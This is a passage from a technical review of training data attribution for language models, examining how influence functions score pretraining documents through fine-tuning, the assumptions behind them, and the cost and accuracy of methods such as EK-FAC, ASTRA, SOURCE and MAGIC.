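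The cruder version was still good enough for their purpose. In one test, they gave random labels to pretraining images of the digits 5 to 9, kept the correct labels for 0 to 4, and fine-tuned on 0 to 4 only. A small network that learned to weight the pretraining images gave the correctly labelled ones more than 100 times as much weight as the others. In predicting protein functions, learned task weights raised the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, from 74.7 to 78.6. They report that the number of unrolled steps made little difference in their second application, which used heart recordings. But they update the settings many times during training, so later updates can correct earlier errors. An influence score is a single estimate for a single example, so no later update corrects its errors.

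A newer tool, REPLAY, can differentiate through an entire fine-tuning run instead of one step, but each query needs its own backward pass. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use fewer passes by starting each one from a weighted mixture of query gradients. Differentiation is linear, so each pass returns the same mixture of the queries' scores, and from a few well-chosen mixtures they estimate the scores for many more queries. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, each trained in one stage.

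Among recent experiments, those by Lee and colleagues come closest to the two-stage problem. They trained models first on web text or code, then on arithmetic. Exact scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, with linear datamodeling scores above 0.99, but only for arithmetic data within short stretches of the second stage. Deng and colleagues likewise scored only the data they used to fine-tune GPT-2 and Llama. None of these experiments continued the backward pass from fine-tuning into pretraining to score the pretraining documents.

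## How far do real training runs depart from the assumptions?

No one has yet managed to differentiate exactly through all of pretraining, so scores for pretraining documents still depend on approximations. These approximations make five main assumptions about training.

| Assumption | Calculations that need it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining ended where its gradient is zero | The formulas for frozen and for fully fine-tuned layers, and the hybrid that unrolls only fine-tuning |
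| The curvature matrices have inverses | The same three |
| Fine-tuning stays in one basin | Every method, if its scores are to predict retraining |
| The starting point pulls equally in every direction | Only the formula with the proximity term |
| A first-order change is enough | Every method |

SOURCE avoids the first two but adds assumptions of its own about averages.

### Unfinished training and flat directions

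The response of the pretrained weights, $-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z)$, comes from differentiating the condition $\nabla L_{pt}(\theta_{pt}) = 0$. Developers rarely train a large model until this condition holds. Grosse and colleagues note that doing so would take a lot of compute and could cause overfitting.

Suppose the gradient at the end of pretraining is $g$ instead of zero. If someone removes document $z$ and trains on to a nearby minimum, the weights move by roughly

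$$-H_{pt}^{-1}g + \frac{1}{N}H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z).$$

The influence function predicts only the second term, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term is the effect of training for longer, and it would occur even without removing any training data.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured this drift in an image classifier trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. After two more passes through the same images, the loss on one test image had fallen by 0.679 and the loss on another had risen by 0.066.

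The formula for frozen layers also assumes that the gradient for the new head is zero, which fine-tuning often doesn't achieve either. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one reason single-stage scores did poorly in most of its tests.

Flat directions can make influence scores less accurate even in tiny networks that have converged. Basu and colleagues trained one on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay, the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508.

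Bao and colleagues add damping to their Gauss-Newton matrices to make them invertible, and they fold the proximity strength $\alpha$ into the fine-tuning damping, $\lambda_{ft}$. Raising $\lambda_{ft}$ to stabilise the inversion therefore also changes the scores' underlying assumption about how much of the starting point fine-tuning preserves.

### Does fine-tuning stay in one basin?

If removing a document sends fine-tuning into a different basin (a region of low loss around a minimum), no derivative at the original weights will predict the result, even if it is computed exactly by unrolling.

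In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how easily this happens. They copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical batches. Then they measured the barrier between the trained networks, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line connecting their weights. If there is no barrier, they count the two networks as in the same basin.

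Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, which supports the assumption for fine-tuning. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable. Kwok and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence about the effects of ordinary randomness in training. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model generally end in the same loss basin, but Juneja and colleagues (2023) found language models whose runs end in different basins.

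The formula for the pretrained weights' response assumes that pretraining stays in the same basin when a document is removed. This assumption looks less safe for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Early in training from random weights, changing a single weight reliably made the two copies diverge. Removing a document that the model would have seen early is also a small early change, so it could lead pretraining to a different basin. The sensitivity fell quickly as training went on, so the assumption is more plausible for documents that appear late.

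### What a small distance shows

Bao and colleagues checked whether fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones, an assumption behind the proximity term. They compared two pairs of public language models, BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version BLOOMZ-560m, and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b, using only the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers.

| | BLOOM-560m and BLOOMZ-560m | Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b |
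|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 368.7 | 94.5 |
| Penalty at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ | 0.0184 | 0.0047 |
| Final fine-tuning loss | 1.6132 | 0.8209 |

The distance (not squared) was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. Bao and colleagues call the added loss negligible, and it is about 1% of the final loss for the first pair and 0.6% for the second. But it is small partly because they chose a small $\alpha$. More importantly, distance does not measure how the final weights respond to a change in the starting weights, which is what the score depends on.

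Suppose two fine-tuning runs each have one weight, which starts at its pretrained value of 3 and ends at 3.1. Run A uses the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 3.1)^2$ and reaches its minimum. Run B uses $\tfrac12(\theta - 13)^2$ and stops after one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01. In both runs, the weight moves by 0.1, about 3% of its pretrained value, and the curvature is 1. According to the formula with $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, about 0.0001 of a shift in the starting weight survives fine-tuning in either run. The true fraction is 0 in run A and 0.99 in run B.

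The runs differ in the slope at the end of training, which is 0 in run A and 9.9 in run B. Dividing the slope by the distance gives $\alpha = 0$ for run A and $\alpha = 99$ for run B. The formula is right for both runs with these values.

The same calculation gives a quick check on real models. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss would need a length of 0.0019 for BLOOMZ and 0.00097 for dolly. Bao and colleagues do not report the actual gradients. If BLOOMZ's had a length of 0.1, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.005, roughly fifty times the value they assumed. Basu and colleagues measured much larger gradients at the end of training, with lengths of about 16 and 20, for two ImageNet classifiers, although these are very different models.

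A direct test would add a small vector $\delta$ to the pretrained weights, fine-tune again with the same data order and random choices, and compare the resulting shift with the prediction

$$\alpha\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,\delta.$$

Kwok and colleagues' procedure already contains most of these steps, but they measured how far apart the networks ended up, not whether the shift matched a prediction. They perturbed the weights with random noise or with the gradient of a batch. For attribution, it would be better to set $\delta$ to the weights' estimated response to a real pretraining document, scaled up enough to stand out from rounding error. Repeating the test with half of $\delta$ would show whether the shift also halves, as it should if the linear approximation holds. Each test needs another fine-tuning run but no more pretraining.

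Comparing the predicted and actual changes in the query's loss would also be useful. Li and colleagues point out that changes in a language model's weights do not necessarily correlate with changes in its behaviour, so the predicted weight changes might match the actual ones even when the predicted change in loss is wrong.

### Is an equal pull in every direction realistic?

For a quadratic loss, the Euclidean penalty is well justified. Bae and colleagues (2022) note that plain gradient descent on such a loss ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point. The proximity term selects the same point as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Neural networks behave differently because they can learn new features during fine-tuning, and recent theory shows how this changes the role of the starting point.

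*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network multiplies each input by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. Each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. Pretraining leaves some coefficients active (nonzero) and the others at zero. Fine-tuning then follows the gradient in infinitely small steps until the network fits the new data.

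Many sets of coefficients may fit these data equally well. Declèves and colleagues show that training chooses among them as if it were minimising a penalty. When $u_i$ and $v_i$ start out nearly equal in size, the leading part of this penalty is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{inactive}} |\beta_i| \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \big(|\beta_i| - \operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i\big),$$

where $\beta_i^0$ is the pretrained coefficient. An active coefficient costs nothing as long as it keeps its sign, however much its size changes. Reversing its sign costs $2|\beta_i|$, and activating a new coefficient costs $|\beta_i|$. The sizes of the pretrained coefficients appear only in a smaller correction.

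The table compares this penalty with the squared distance that the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ move, which is what the proximity term measures.

| Change in a coefficient | Leading penalty | Squared distance in weight space |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 0 | 3.06 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 to −1 | 2 | 2.2 |

By Euclidean distance, shrinking the large coefficient is the most expensive of the three changes, but to leading order it is free.

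A document that shifts a pretrained coefficient from 5 to 4.99 leaves the leading penalty unchanged. To change the penalty, a document has to make a zero coefficient nonzero, set a nonzero one to zero, or reverse a coefficient's sign. An influence score is a derivative, which describes gradual changes, so it is poorly suited to detecting these abrupt ones.

The smaller correction still matters when several solutions keep the pretrained signs. Suppose pretraining leaves two coefficients at 0.9 and 0.3, and the fine-tuning data require only that they add up to 1. The leading penalty is zero for every positive solution. Gradient descent on this network preserves the ratio of the two coefficients, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, a Euclidean penalty on the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives exactly the same result. A Euclidean penalty on the coefficients themselves would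 instead preserve their difference, so they would end at 0.8 and 0.2.

In this model, the proximity term can work well when fine-tuning only rescales features that pretraining already learned, but it is misleading when fine-tuning adds or reverses features. How often each happens in a language model is unknown. The theory covers only linear prediction with plain gradient descent, not Adam.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find that size can matter even to leading order. They study a similar network, but before fine-tuning they keep only its pretrained features and reset its prediction to zero, which is closer to giving a classifier a new head.

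They distinguish four regimes, depending on how large the weights of each layer were before pretraining and how large the new output weights are. In two of them, pretraining has no effect on which solution fine-tuning reaches. In another, training minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^0|},$$

so using a feature costs a quarter as much if its pretrained coefficient was four times as large. The remaining regime combines some dependence on pretraining with a preference for solutions that use few features.

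Here the pretrained coefficients determine how strongly training discourages the use of each feature, whereas the proximity term pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. Giving every weight its own fixed $\alpha$ would therefore not be enough, because a pretraining document can change how strongly each feature is discouraged.

Anguita and colleagues also pretrained an image classifier on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on two others. Changing the initial scale of the classifier's layers affected its accuracy after fine-tuning, roughly as the theory predicts. A single penalty is therefore unlikely to suit every network, even when the data are the same.

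### How large a change can a derivative predict?

Removing one document from a corpus of $N$ documents changes the training loss by a fraction of about $1/N$, so a linear approximation is most plausible for single documents. But someone deciding how much to pay a publisher needs to know the effect of removing thousands of documents together. Bae and colleagues found that, for a small digit classifier, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data. A two-stage score uses a linear approximation twice, so an error in the estimated shift of the pretrained weights carries over into the fine-tuning step.

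Influence functions may be less accurate for deep networks, even when estimating the effect of a single training example. On the Iris dataset, Basu and colleagues found that as they added layers, the loss became more sharply curved and the estimated weight changes matched the actual ones less closely.

### The fragility debate

These problems led Basu and colleagues to conclude in 2020 that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. Increasing the width of their Iris network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results from 0.82 to 0.56. For two test images on the ImageNet classifier, they retrained without each of the 50 highest-scoring training images in turn, and the correlations were below 0.15. They acknowledged that the retraining results at this scale were noisy.

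Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the scores accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They found that most of the mismatch between the scores and retraining arises because retraining starts from fresh weights, has no damping and continues towards a minimum.

The scores do estimate a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained model and raises the loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to the model's predictions on the training data and movement away from its current weights. Without the term for that example, the current weights are already optimal for this objective, so it does not matter whether training converged. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the scores' rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99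 with the proximal Bregman response function.

This reply works for the pretraining stage, where it gives the response to a document a clear meaning even if pretraining stopped early. It fails when applied unchanged to fine-tuning, because the modified objective contains only the fine-tuned weights and their predictions, so the pretrained weights would have zero influence.

One can repair this by adding a pull towards the fine-tuned weights shifted by $\delta$, the change in the pretrained weights. The modified problem is then to find the change $\Delta$ in the fine-tuned weights that minimises

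$$D(\Delta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\Delta - \delta\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ measures how much the predictions on the fine-tuning data change. For small $\delta$ the solution is $\Delta = \alpha(G_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\delta$, where $G_{ft}$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the proximity formula again, and it no longer requires fine-tuning to have converged.

Apart from linearisation and solver errors, the two-stage score therefore also gives exactly the effect that would occur if fine-tuning preserved as much of a shift as it could without changing the fine-tuned predictions too much. That fine-tuning behaves this way is an assumption. As Bae and colleagues argue, a local estimate like this may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But someone who wants to know whether pretraining data caused a fine-tuned model's behaviour needs to know what actual fine-tuning would have done.

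### Influence without a unique optimum

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend influence functions differently. They ask how removing an example changes the distribution of models that random choices in training can produce. Like Sindlinger and colleagues, they argue that poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining may simply reflect noise. In their experiments, some examples barely changed the average output but greatly changed how much the output varied between runs.

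They also prove that influence functions arise as a limit of unrolling, even when the loss has many minima. As training continues, the exact response to an example approaches the usual influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero and a run that converges to a minimum fast enough. It also requires every curvature to be either exactly zero or clearly above zero, which is doubtful for large networks with many nearly flat directions.

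The theorem does not determine the component in the flat directions, which depends on the course of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider this component safe to ignore in the tasks they tested. In a small regression problem on concrete strength, the gradients of the outputs they measured had almost no component in these directions, and influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% with unrolling late in training.

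For a model trained in two stages, the argument supports the pretraining half of the formula if pretraining ran long enough. But it also implies that after long fine-tuning, a pretraining document's effect remains only in the flat directions, which is the part that Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave out.

If queries to a fine-tuned language model were as insensitive to these directions as the outputs in the concrete experiment, pretraining documents would have almost no influence after long fine-tuning. But most fine-tuning stops well before this limit, and the theorem does not cover shorter runs.

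## How are the scores computed for models with millions or billions of weights?

A single-stage influence score needs one inverse-Hessian-vector product per query, while a score for a pretraining document needs two, one with the curvature matrix of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_{ft}$ and one with that of the pretraining loss at $\theta_{pt}$. The same inverse cannot be used for both because the two matrices are computed from different data and at different weights, and they also differ in size if the output layer changes.

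How much of the calculation carries over to the next query depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | Needs computing once for each |
|---|---|
| Compact summary of the pretraining curvature | pretrained model |
| Compact summary of the fine-tuning curvature | fine-tuned model |
| The two inverse-Hessian-vector products | query |
| Pretraining gradient at $\theta_{pt}$ | document |

A developer with ten fine-tuned versions of one base model therefore needs only one summary of the pretraining curvature. The document gradients do not depend on the query or on fine-tuning, but each has as many entries as the model has weights. Storing them all is rarely possible, so most methods recompute them for every new batch of queries.

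### Conjugate gradients and the squared Hessian

Chen and colleagues build no summary of the curvature. For each product they solve the linear system $Hx = b$ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that treats the system as a minimisation problem. The quadratic

$$\tfrac12 x^\top H x - b^\top x$$

has slope $Hx - b$, so its lowest point is the solution. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product and moves in a new direction, chosen so that it does not undo the progress along earlier ones.

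If $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic falls without limit in that direction. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply both sides of the system by $H$ and solve $H^2x = Hb$. Squaring makes every nonzero eigenvalue positive without changing the solution. For an eigenvalue of $-0.5$, the new system is $0.25x = -0.5b$, which gives $x = -2b$, the same solution as the original $-0.5x = b$.

Using $H^2$ instead of $H$ slows convergence because it squares the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Each iteration also needs two Hessian-vector products instead of one. If the curvatures range from 0.001 to 1, the worst-case error shrinks by about 6% per iteration with $H$ but only 0.2% with $H^2$. At the slower rate, 200 iterations remove about a third of the error. Conjugate gradients often converge faster than this when many of the curvatures are similar.

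To speed up convergence, Chen and colleagues add damping to the squared matrix and solve $(H^2 + \lambda I)x = Hb$. Along a direction with curvature $h$, this multiplies $b$ by $h/(h^2 + \lambda)$, whereas ordinary damping multiplies it by $1/(h + \lambda)$. The table uses $\lambda = 0.01$, the value they used for the pretraining stage of the digit classifier.

| Curvature $h$ | No damping | Ordinary damping | Damping of $H^2$ |
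|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −10 | −11.1 | −5 |

Ordinary damping gives flat directions the largest multiplier. When the squared matrix is damped instead, the multiplier peaks at a curvature of $\sqrt\lambda$, here 0.1, and much flatter directions contribute little to the score. For the bird-and-frog network, Chen and colleagues set the pretraining damping to $10^{-8}$, which moves the peak to a curvature of 0.0001. Damping affects the fine-tuning product less when the pretrained layers are also trained, because the proximity term raises the curvature of the shared parameters' flat directions to 0.02. A damping of $10^{-6}$ then lowers their multiplier only from 50 to 49.9.

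The total cost of a query is of order

$$(m\,p_1 + n\,p_2)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the number of pretraining examples, $p_1$ the number of weights in the pretrained model, $n$ and $p_2$ the same quantities for fine-tuning, and $r$ the number of iterations. Every iteration passes over a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues reduced this by computing the pretraining Hessian on 1,000 sampled images, a tenth of the bird-and-frog set. With 200 iterations of conjugate gradients, scoring all the pretraining images took 230 seconds on one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

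The largest model in the paper was the frozen ELMo encoder, with 93.6 million weights. Computing a score for this model took 0.94 seconds per pretraining sentence on average, or about 16 minutes for the 1,000 sampled sentences. At that rate, one machine would need about 326 days to score all 30 million sentences in the pretraining corpus. Each sentence can be scored independently, so a hundred machines could finish in a little over three days.

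Sampling becomes unavoidable with a corpus of billions of words, and it creates a problem of its own. As Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note, conjugate gradients tend to struggle when each iteration draws a new random batch. Koh and Liang used a simpler method, LiSSA, which tolerates this better. It repeats the update

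$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma\,\big(b - (G + \lambda I)x\big),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a random batch and $\gamma$ is a step size. The term in brackets is the amount by which the current $x$ still misses the target.

LiSSA may need thousands of these steps for each query, and its step size $\gamma$ is hard to tune. Stopping after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\gamma J)$ to the damping, by the same algebra that converted training length into damping in SOURCE. With a step size of 0.1, stopping after 200 steps adds about 0.05, so a developer who stops early gets a score computed with more damping than they chose.

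### EK-FAC: a compact summary for each layer

Bao and colleagues needed a method that takes less computation per query for language models, so they use EK-FAC for both stages. EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and keeps only the diagonal blocks, one for each layer. This treats the curvature of one layer as unrelated to that of another. Even one block is far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries.

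The next step uses the way a layer's gradient is built. Let $x$ be the layer's input at one token and $s$ the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is the product $s\,x^\top$, so the block is an average of products of two small matrices:

$$G_{layer} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,xx^\top \otimes ss^\top\,\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

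Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation, called K-FAC, averages the inputs and the slopes separately, as if they were independent. This makes it possible to invert the two small matrices instead of the large one. To estimate the slopes, one samples the target tokens from the model's own predictions, because this gives the Gauss-Newton matrix for the usual language-modelling loss.

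The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and processes two equally common tokens. If the input and the slope are both 2 at one token and both 0 at the other, the true curvature is the average of 16 and 0, which is 8. If instead the input is 2 and the slope is 0 at one token, and the input is 0 and the slope is 2 at the other, the true curvature is 0. K-FAC gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ in both cases.

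The letter E in EK-FAC stands for the correction of this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of the two small matrices, $Q_x$ and $Q_s$, as a set of directions. It then measures the average squared gradient along each direction and uses these values, $\Lambda$, as the curvatures. In the one-weight example this gives 8 and 0, as it should. To multiply a gradient $V$, written as a matrix of the same shape as the layer, by the inverse, one

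1. rotates it into these directions, $\tilde V = Q_s^\top V Q_x$;
2. divides each entry by its curvature plus damping, $\tilde V_{ij}/(\Lambda_{ij} + \lambda)$;
3. rotates the result back.

This takes a few matrix multiplications per layer and no iterations. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested each approximation separately on small networks that classify images of digits. They found that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error, which supports correcting them. But the correction changes only the eigenvalues, so any error in the eigenvectors remains.

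Bao and colleagues fit one set of matrices on pretraining data at $\theta_{pt}$ and another on fine-tuning data at $\theta_{ft}$. For the fine-tuning matrices, the proximity strength $\alpha$ is part of the damping in step 2. Trying several values of $\alpha$ takes little compute because only the division changes, whereas conjugate gradients would have to solve a new system for each value. Replacing the division with an exponential gives the surviving fraction according to SOURCE, also without refitting the matrices.

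### How much storage it takes

For a weight matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, EK-FAC stores the eigenvectors of both small matrices and one curvature for each weight:

$$d_{in}^2 + d_{out}^2 + d_{in}d_{out}.$$

An attention matrix is usually square, with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. It has $d^2$ weights and requires storing $3d^2$ numbers, three times as many. The matrices in the feed-forward (MLP) layers usually go from $d$ to $4d$ or back. Each has $4d^2$ weights and requires storing $d^2 + 16d^2 + 4d^2 = 21d^2$ numbers, 5.25 times as many. Most of these, $16d^2$, are for the eigenvectors on the wide side.

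A standard transformer block has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, and its summary for one stage stores an average of 4.5 numbers per weight, or 9 for both stages. For a model with 2.5 billion weights in these matrices, the two summaries take 90 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The layers are independent, so a program can load them one at a time rather than hold everything in memory. Some implementations merge three of the attention matrices into one with $d$ inputs and $3d$ outputs, which raises the storage for those matrices from 3 numbers per weight to 4.33 for each stage.

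### What the layer blocks leave out

Bao and colleagues apply EK-FAC to the weight matrices of the attention and MLP layers. The score leaves out other weights, such as the embeddings. If a document mainly helped the model learn a rare name, and much of that learning is stored in the name's embedding, the document will rank too low.

Dropping the curvature between layers may matter more in two stages than in one, because fine-tuning can compensate for a shift in one layer by changing another. The earlier example had two weights, $w = 2$ and $\theta = 3$, and the fine-tuning loss $\tfrac12(\theta w - 6)^2$. If both weights now come from pretraining and $\alpha = 0.01$, the full proximity formula preserves 31% of a shift in $w$ and moves $\theta$ the other way by 46% of the shift, which keeps the product close to 6. With separate blocks, the formula uses only the curvature of 9 along $w$, so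 it preserves 0.1% of the shift and does not move $\theta$.

With a new head on frozen layers, using separate blocks would leave out the head's readjustment entirely, because the mixed derivatives $C$ lie outside the blocks. In the example with the pretraining number 5, the predicted change in the loss would then be a fall of 0.09 instead of a rise of 0.045. Using EK-FAC only for the two inverses and computing the product with $C$ by ordinary differentiation avoids this error.

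### The comparison on the Penn Treebank

To see how much accuracy EK-FAC loses, Bao and colleagues trained a small GPT-NeoX language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. They used scores from conjugate gradients as the reference and measured their rank correlation with scores from three methods that need less computation.

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients |
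|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 |
| LiSSA | 0.518 |
| Dot product of the two gradients | 0.219 |

The dot product omits the inverse, so the gap between its correlation of 0.219 and EK-FAC's 0.612 suggests that EK-FAC captures a good part of the curvature. With enough steps and the same damping, LiSSA should approach the same answer as conjugate gradients, so its correlation of 0.518 probably reflects the number of steps and the step size more than the method.

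This test covers only one training stage. A two-stage score applies two EK-FAC inverses in a row, and errors from the first carry into the second. The reference is also an approximation, so the correlations measure how closely two ways of computing a score agree, without testing either against retraining.

### Correcting EK-FAC with a few hundred iterations

EK-FAC is fast but its error is fixed, while LiSSA can become as accurate as one likes but takes very long. Wang and colleagues combine them in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer, multiplies it by the actual Gauss-Newton matrix to see how far it misses the target, and uses EK-FAC again to turn the miss into a correction:

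$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma\,(G_{EK} + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big(b - (G + \lambda I)x\big).$$

Here $G_{EK}$ is the EK-FAC matrix, with its own damping $\tilde\lambda$. Suppose the target is 1, the true curvature is 2 and EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 2.5. The first estimate of the solution is $1/2.5 = 0.4$. Multiplying this by the true curvature gives 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target, so the correction is $0.2/2.5 = 0.08$ and the next estimate is 0.48. The one after that is 0.496, and further estimates approach the correct value of 0.5. With random batches the steps have to be smaller, and Wang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.01$. In their tests ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

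The extra accuracy improved the scores in almost every setting tested. For a convolutional image classifier, with averaging over several trained models, the linear datamodeling score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with the more accurate method. This gain was unusually large because EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers.

Part of the improvement came from the flat directions. LiSSA solves the steep directions first and the flat ones much later, and the scores kept improving while only the flat ones were still changing. Restricting the calculation to steep directions made the scores worse. The flat directions should matter at least as much for pretraining documents, because a shift in the pretrained weights survives fine-tuning mainly in directions where the fine-tuning loss is flat.

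ASTRA uses the Gauss-Newton matrix of the whole network, so it can restore the interactions between layers that EK-FAC drops. A two-stage score would need two ASTRA runs per query, the second starting from the result of the first. Each run would add a few hundred iterations, which is much less computation than computing a gradient for every document in a large corpus. Wang and colleagues tested only scores for data from a single stage.

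### What SOURCE and exact differentiation cost

SOURCE uses the same kind of EK-FAC matrices, fitted at each of several checkpoints. According to Bae and colleagues, scoring data from all segments takes $C$ times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, where $C$ is the number of checkpoints (they used six). Scoring only pretraining documents requires their gradients only at the pretraining checkpoints. With three checkpoints in each stage, SOURCE therefore takes six curvature fits and three passes over the corpus, compared with two fits and one pass for Bao and colleagues' method.

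A version of SOURCE that needs less computation averages the weights within each segment and computes the curvature and gradients once, at the average. With one segment per stage, it takes two fits and one pass, as the proximity term does, so the choice between them depends on whether the checkpoints are available and need not depend on computation. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson* that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers released only final weights, outsiders can apply SOURCE and MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning runs.

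They also give figures for MAGIC's exact backward pass. Over $N$ training steps, the original scheme needs computation of order $N\log N$ and disk space of order $\log N$. Their alternative reduces the computation to order $N$ but needs disk space of order $\sqrt N$, or about 100 saved states for 10,000 steps. The hybrid that unrolls only fine-tuning would need this computation and disk space for every query.

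### Current software

Three open-source libraries cover most of these methods. Kronfluence computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores in PyTorch, and Quirke and colleagues report that it works for models up to the size of Llama 3 8B. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, used it to compute damped EK-FAC scores. *dattri* (2024) provides many attribution methods through a common interface, along with a set of benchmarks with language models up to GPT-2.

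*Bergson*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is the newest of the three. Version 2.4.0, released in October 2026, includes EK-FAC, SOURCE, ASTRA and MAGIC and can run on models with more than 70 billion weights. Its release page compares the methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The last column shows how much more the query's loss rose after retraining without the top 1% of the data than after a random removal.

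| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.931 | 0.100 |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| SOURCE | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.156 | 0.021 |
| Semantic search | 0.132 | 0.049 |

A better solver therefore helped far more here than SOURCE's extra checkpoints. All these scores are for the fine-tuning data, and the release page does not list the two-stage score with a proximity term among its methods. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In the library's own paper four months earlier, which also used GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, EK-FAC reached only 0.257 and SOURCE 0.387. EleutherAI warns that untuned damping can lower the scores of very small models.

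### Which documents get a score at all

After the two products are computed, the method still needs the gradients of the pretraining documents, which take the most computation for a web-scale corpus. Bao and colleagues avoid most of this work by using a nearest-neighbour search to pick the pretraining texts most similar to the query and computing influence scores only for those.

The influence scores can then lower the rank of an irrelevant candidate, but they cannot recover a document that the search rejected. If the candidates include only 30 of the 100 most influential documents, the other 70 will be missing from any ranking. The search will tend to miss documents that shaped a skill without sharing the query's subject, such as a page of worked algebra that helps with a question about train timetables. Quirke and colleagues state that influence typically cannot be predicted from wording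 or meaning alone.

EleutherAI's results are more mixed. Semantic search ranked random subsets of the data poorly, with a score of 0.132. Yet removing the top 1% of texts ranked by simple word matching raised the loss almost as much as removing EK-FAC's top 1%, and the error margins overlap. Similarity may therefore find many of the most helpful texts when the query is ordinary prose similar to the training data, but a query to a fine-tuned assistant often doesn't resemble any pretraining text that closely.

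One can estimate how many high-scoring documents the search missed by scoring a random sample of the rejected ones. If one in 10,000 of the sampled documents scores higher than the hundredth-best candidate, a corpus of 100 million documents contains about 10,000 such documents, and the published top 100 mostly reflects which documents the search selected.

The other way to save work is to compute each gradient once and store it in compressed form. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one gradient of a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes in half precision, so the gradients for 100 million documents would take 1.6 million terabytes. Their method keeps the EK-FAC directions with the highest curvature and finds the combinations of them along which the training gradients vary most. It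 then stores only the sign of each gradient's component along each combination, plus a common scale for each layer. This takes less than 16 kilobytes per example, so 100 million documents fit into 1.6 terabytes.

On fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, these compressed gradients reproduced EK-FAC rankings about as well as other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. Each gradient still has to be computed once, but the stored gradients could then be reused for every model fine-tuned from the same base. Heo and colleagues tested only single-stage scores. Their method may work less well for two-stage scores because it discards directions where the pretraining loss is flat, even if a change to the weights along those directions would survive fine-tuning.

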